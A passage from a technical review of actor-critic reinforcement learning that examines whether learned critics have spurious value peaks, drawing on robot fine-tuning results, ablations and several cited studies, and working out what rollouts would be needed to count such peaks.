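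Tests with deliberate disturbances are better evidence that online experience helped. When someone rearranged the tray while the robot was reaching, the robot's recovery rate rose from 70% to 88% over 50 trials. The robot may have improved because failures corrected false values, or because it had encountered more unusual situations.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the critic's gradient was informative. They took actions from the imitation policy, measured how well each action's departure from the policy's average matched the gradient, and compared this with the progress that followed. The rank correlations were 0.36 for the AirPods and 0.28 for the eggs. The gradient was therefore somewhat informative near the imitation policy's own actions, but the test provides little evidence about actions farther away.

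Training changed the actions only slightly but raised their estimates considerably:

| Measure | AirPods, before | AirPods, after | Eggs, before | Eggs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearby demonstrations | 9.93 | 10.02 | 7.35 | 7.48 |
| Critic's estimate of the policy's actions | 32.79 | 37.66 | 53.84 | 59.66 |
| Critic's estimate of the demonstrations | 33.58 | 33.58 | 54.24 | 54.24 |

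The estimates rose by 15% and 11%, while the distances grew by only 1% and 2%. An actor that had found a narrow false peak close to the data would produce this pattern, and so would one that had learned a small, real correction for inserting an earbud. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher critic scores "cannot separate genuine gains from exploitation of critic errors", and that small changes in the actions do not rule out exploitation. Their independent evidence is task success, which shows that following the critic helped overall, but not whether false peaks held the policy back at particular steps. Determining that would require comparing the critic's error with the size of the change in action.

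Two ablations suggest that the quality of the gradient mattered. Without an extra loss that keeps the forecasts accurate, success on the AirPods task fell from 92% to 80%. The forecast error was about ten times larger, so training evaluated the critic farther from the data. Without the fixed step length, success fell to 76% and the training loss oscillated. This second result suggests that the gradients varied widely in size. Sharp false peaks could cause that, but so could an ordinary critic whose slopes vary between states.

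Visible failures also help only if the reward reflects them. When Shi and colleagues rewarded only the final outcome, success fell to 60%, below the imitation policy. The closed case looks much the same with or without the earbuds inside, and the robot often put it down without inserting them.

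## How common the peaks are: measurements on trained critics

Measuring how often spurious maxima occur would require locating them in trained critics and testing each one in the environment. Several studies do part of this, but none of them counts spurious maxima.

### What a count would require

A full measurement would have four steps:

1. Choose states that the trained actor visits, and in each one climb the critic from many starting actions until the estimate stops rising. The distinct endpoints are the critic's maxima, and the share of starts that ends at each one gives the size of its basin of attraction.
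2. Reset the simulator to that state, force the action at the maximum, let the actor choose every later action, and record the discounted return.
3. Repeat this rollout and average the returns, because chance in the environment or the policy makes a single return unreliable.
4. Do the same at nearby actions, to see whether the true value also peaks there and how far the overestimate extends.

The last step is necessary because a critic can overestimate the value of a genuine maximum. In the bump example, by contrast, the peak is false because the true value has no maximum there. The true value rises steadily as the action moves toward 0, from 0.36 at an action of 0.8 to 0.52 at the critic's peak and 0.64 at an action of 0.6.

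Detecting that slope takes far more rollouts than detecting the overestimate. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, about 15 rollouts are enough to put the average return three standard errors below the estimate of 1.31. But the true values at 0.6 and 0.696 differ by only 0.12, so separating them by three standard errors takes nearly 1,200 rollouts of each action. Using the same random numbers for both actions can reduce that number considerably. If the simulator and the actor are both deterministic, one rollout per action is enough.

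The rollouts are also long. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 460 steps before a reward counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Testing five maxima in each of 100 states, with 64 rollouts per maximum, would take almost 15 million steps, compared with one million for many of the training runs described earlier. Measuring the width of each peak would add to that total. A grid with ten values per dimension has a million points in six action dimensions, so in practice one would sample along a few lines through the peak.

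The number of peaks found also depends on how small a peak can be and still count. The critics in 1D-TOY had many tiny peaks in flat regions, where they can trap an actor, though peaks that small would hardly matter on a slope.

Jain and colleagues' plot of the critic for unrestricted Hopper shows one broad hill, and Lee and colleagues found that the critic was strictly concave at 14–47% of actions. Studies like these examined the critic's shape but did not compare its maxima with the returns from taking the actions at those maxima.

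### Average estimates and average returns

In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues compared DDPG's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the returns of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the replay buffer. They did not search for maxima, and the current actor chose every action, so the comparison tests only the actor's chosen action in each state.

An average over states can easily hide narrow peaks. Suppose the actor is on the false bump in 5% of states, where the estimate is 0.8 too high, and the critic is exact in all the others. The average estimate is then 0.04 too high, the same as if the critic had a harmless excess of 0.04 at every action. If the critic were instead about 0.04 too low in the other 95% of states, the average error would be zero despite the peaks.

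Because bootstrapping spreads errors to earlier states, a large average error may also come from a few peaks many steps later.

If the critic never underestimates, the average excess limits how many states can have a large excess. With an average of 0.04, at most 5% of states can have an excess of 0.8 or more. This limit probably doesn't apply to TD3's critics, because taking the minimum of two estimates tends to produce values that are too low.

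In the same paper, Fujimoto and colleagues also compared two ways of having a different network evaluate the actor's choice in the training target, and the results offer a clue about the source of the error. In the first, a slowly updated copy of the critic evaluated the current actor's action, and overestimation was about as bad as with DDPG. In the second, they trained two actors and two critics, and each critic's targets used the other critic's estimates. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it.

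An error peculiar to one network should mostly disappear when a separately trained network evaluates the same action. Part of the overestimation was therefore probably of this kind, which would include accidental false peaks. The rest could be error the two critics shared, since they learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. But the comparison doesn't isolate peaks, because a critic can also overestimate a wide range of actions by accident.

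### Ten more steps uphill

In *Actor-Expert*, Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a program climbs further up the critic's value estimates than its actor does. Their method, an early version of Greedy Actor-Critic, samples actions from the actor and makes the ones the critic rates highest (the top 20%, for example) more likely. The actor outputs a mixture of two normal distributions, and during evaluation the program uses the mean of the one with more weight as its action.

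The critic's training targets are supposed to use the best next action, so Lim and colleagues tested whether this mean was close enough to the critic's maximum. Starting from the mean, they took up to ten steps of gradient ascent on the critic. They tried this only when computing training targets, only when choosing actions in evaluation, and in both.

On Pendulum, the extra steps in evaluation did not improve performance, and using them in the targets barely changed the learning curve. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, extra steps in the targets made learning slower but steadier across runs. Extra steps in evaluation seemed to help if training had not used them. Lim and colleagues concluded that the mean was good enough and that the ascent was not worth the extra computation.

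If high false peaks were common within reach of the actor's action, climbing further up the critic's estimates should often have lowered the real return in evaluation. This happened in the guidance experiments with flow policies, where the actions with the highest estimates succeeded less often. Climbing did no such harm on Pendulum or Swimmer, which is weak evidence that the critics for those two tasks were reliable near the actor's output.

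Another possible explanation for the Pendulum result is that the actor was already at a maximum, real or false, so the extra steps changed nothing. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how far the steps moved the action, how much the estimate rose and what return followed, but Lim and colleagues compared only overall performance. Both tasks also have few action dimensions, one for Pendulum and two for Swimmer, and ten steps from a single starting point cannot find peaks elsewhere in the action range.

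### Forced actions at increasing distances

In *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) forced individual actions and measured what followed. Their critics predict a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. The test used one simulated robot-arm puzzle and critics from eight training runs, each with a million updates on a fixed dataset.

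They took 128 recorded state-action pairs that they had held out, and moved each action toward a random one:

a_δ = (1 − δ) · a_recorded + δ · a_random

The shift δ ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For each shifted action, 64 rollouts took that action once and then followed the trained policy. The prediction error is the absolute difference between the average return of these rollouts and the mean of two critics' estimates.

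Li and colleagues then tested whether two warning signs, both computed without rollouts, tracked the error. These were the disagreement between the two critics and the probability the critics assigned to returns above the dataset's 95th percentile. Across the six shift levels, the error had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the disagreement and 0.886 with the probability of high returns.

Each of these correlations compares only six averages, so they are weaker evidence than they look. A value of 0.943 means that the two rankings order one neighboring pair differently, and 0.886 means that they order two such pairs differently. The error and the disagreement therefore cannot both have risen at every step away from the recorded actions. The correlations also do not show how large the error became, or whether disagreement can identify which of the 768 individual actions have the wrong value.

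This test is hard to use as a count of peaks, mainly because it moves actions toward random points, whereas an actor moves toward actions that the critic overrates. With several action dimensions, random actions rarely land on a narrow peak, so 768 of them would probably miss it. The absolute error also combines overestimates with underestimates, and underestimates do not attract an actor.

Li and colleagues measured overestimation separately when they tested a more pessimistic version of their method, which gives high returns less weight in the critic's training targets. The adaptive version is more pessimistic where the two critics disagree. Value Flows is an earlier method with a similar critic. The table gives overestimation as a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in the dataset.

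| Training target | Overestimation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.380 | 49.0% |
| Fixed pessimism, strength 0.1 | 0.300 | 50.5% |
| Fixed pessimism, strength 0.3 | 0.220 | 45.5% |
| Fixed pessimism, strength 0.6 | 0.105 | 36.5% |
| Adaptive pessimism | 0.165 | 51.5% |
| Value Flows | 0.335 | 28.0% |

The strongest fixed pessimism removed almost three quarters of the overestimation but lowered the success rate by 12.5 points. The adaptive version removed more than half and left the success rate about the same, given standard deviations of around 10 points between runs. Overestimation by this measure is therefore a poor predictor of how well the policy works. One likely reason is that the policy takes the highest-rated of 16 actions proposed by an imitation model, rather than adjusting an action to raise the critic's rating. An overestimated action therefore matters only if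 the imitation model proposes it.

The test also shows that a real count is feasible. It took about 49,000 rollouts for each trained critic, which would be enough to test six of the critic's own maxima in each of 128 states, though not to measure the true value around each one.

### Off-data actions labeled beneficial

Forced rollouts would also help test a more optimistic claim. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Penalization* that many of the off-data actions an offline actor proposes are beneficial, and that penalizing all of them wastes opportunities. If they are right, some of the critic's high estimates away from the data are correct, including some of the peaks.

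DOSER detects off-data actions with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from recorded actions. It adds noise to a proposed action and has the network reconstruct the original. A large reconstruction error suggests the action is unlike the recorded ones. For most of the walking datasets, DOSER treats an action as off-data if its error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on recorded actions.

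DOSER then uses a learned model of the environment to predict the state that would follow an off-data action. It labels the action beneficial if this state resembles those in the dataset and has an estimated value at least as high as that of the state that would follow the best familiar action. Otherwise, it labels the action detrimental. The best familiar action is the one with the highest critic estimate among ten drawn from the imitation model.

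By these labels, beneficial actions far outnumbered detrimental ones on the medium and medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, and the two were about equally common on the medium-expert data. But every part of the label comes from a learned model. The rule also ignores the immediate reward, so an action that earns 1 less reward now but leads to a state worth 0.5 more is labeled beneficial, although it is the worse choice.

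To check the labels, Wang and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates for actions proposed in 10,000 recorded states. The beneficial actions had clearly higher estimates than the detrimental ones. This is circular, because DOSER trains the critic to produce that difference. For a detrimental action, the critic's loss pulls the estimate toward the lowest possible return. For a beneficial one, it pulls the estimate toward

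0.9 · ( Q̂ of the best familiar action + predicted gain in the next state's value )

The two groups could therefore separate in the plot even if the labels were wrong.

The only support from real returns is the scores of whole policies. On nine walking datasets, a version that penalized all off-data actions averaged 91.6. Penalizing only the detrimental ones raised the average to 92.1, and adding a bonus for beneficial ones raised it to 93.2. The full method improved most over the uniform penalty on HalfCheetah medium-replay, where the score rose from 58.8 to 63.0. These improvements are small and come from four training runs per dataset, and penalizing only the detrimental actions lowered the score on three of the nine datasets.

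A further test suggests that the labels contain some real information. When Wang and colleagues replaced the environment model with less accurate versions from early in its training, returns fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tried, and on medium-replay they could fall below those of the uniform penalty. Accurate predictions of the next state evidently helped the policy, which would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary.

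This still doesn't establish that any particular action labeled beneficial was better than the familiar one. Wang and colleagues did not execute the labeled actions in the simulator and compare their returns, so the proportions they report describe learned models' estimates.
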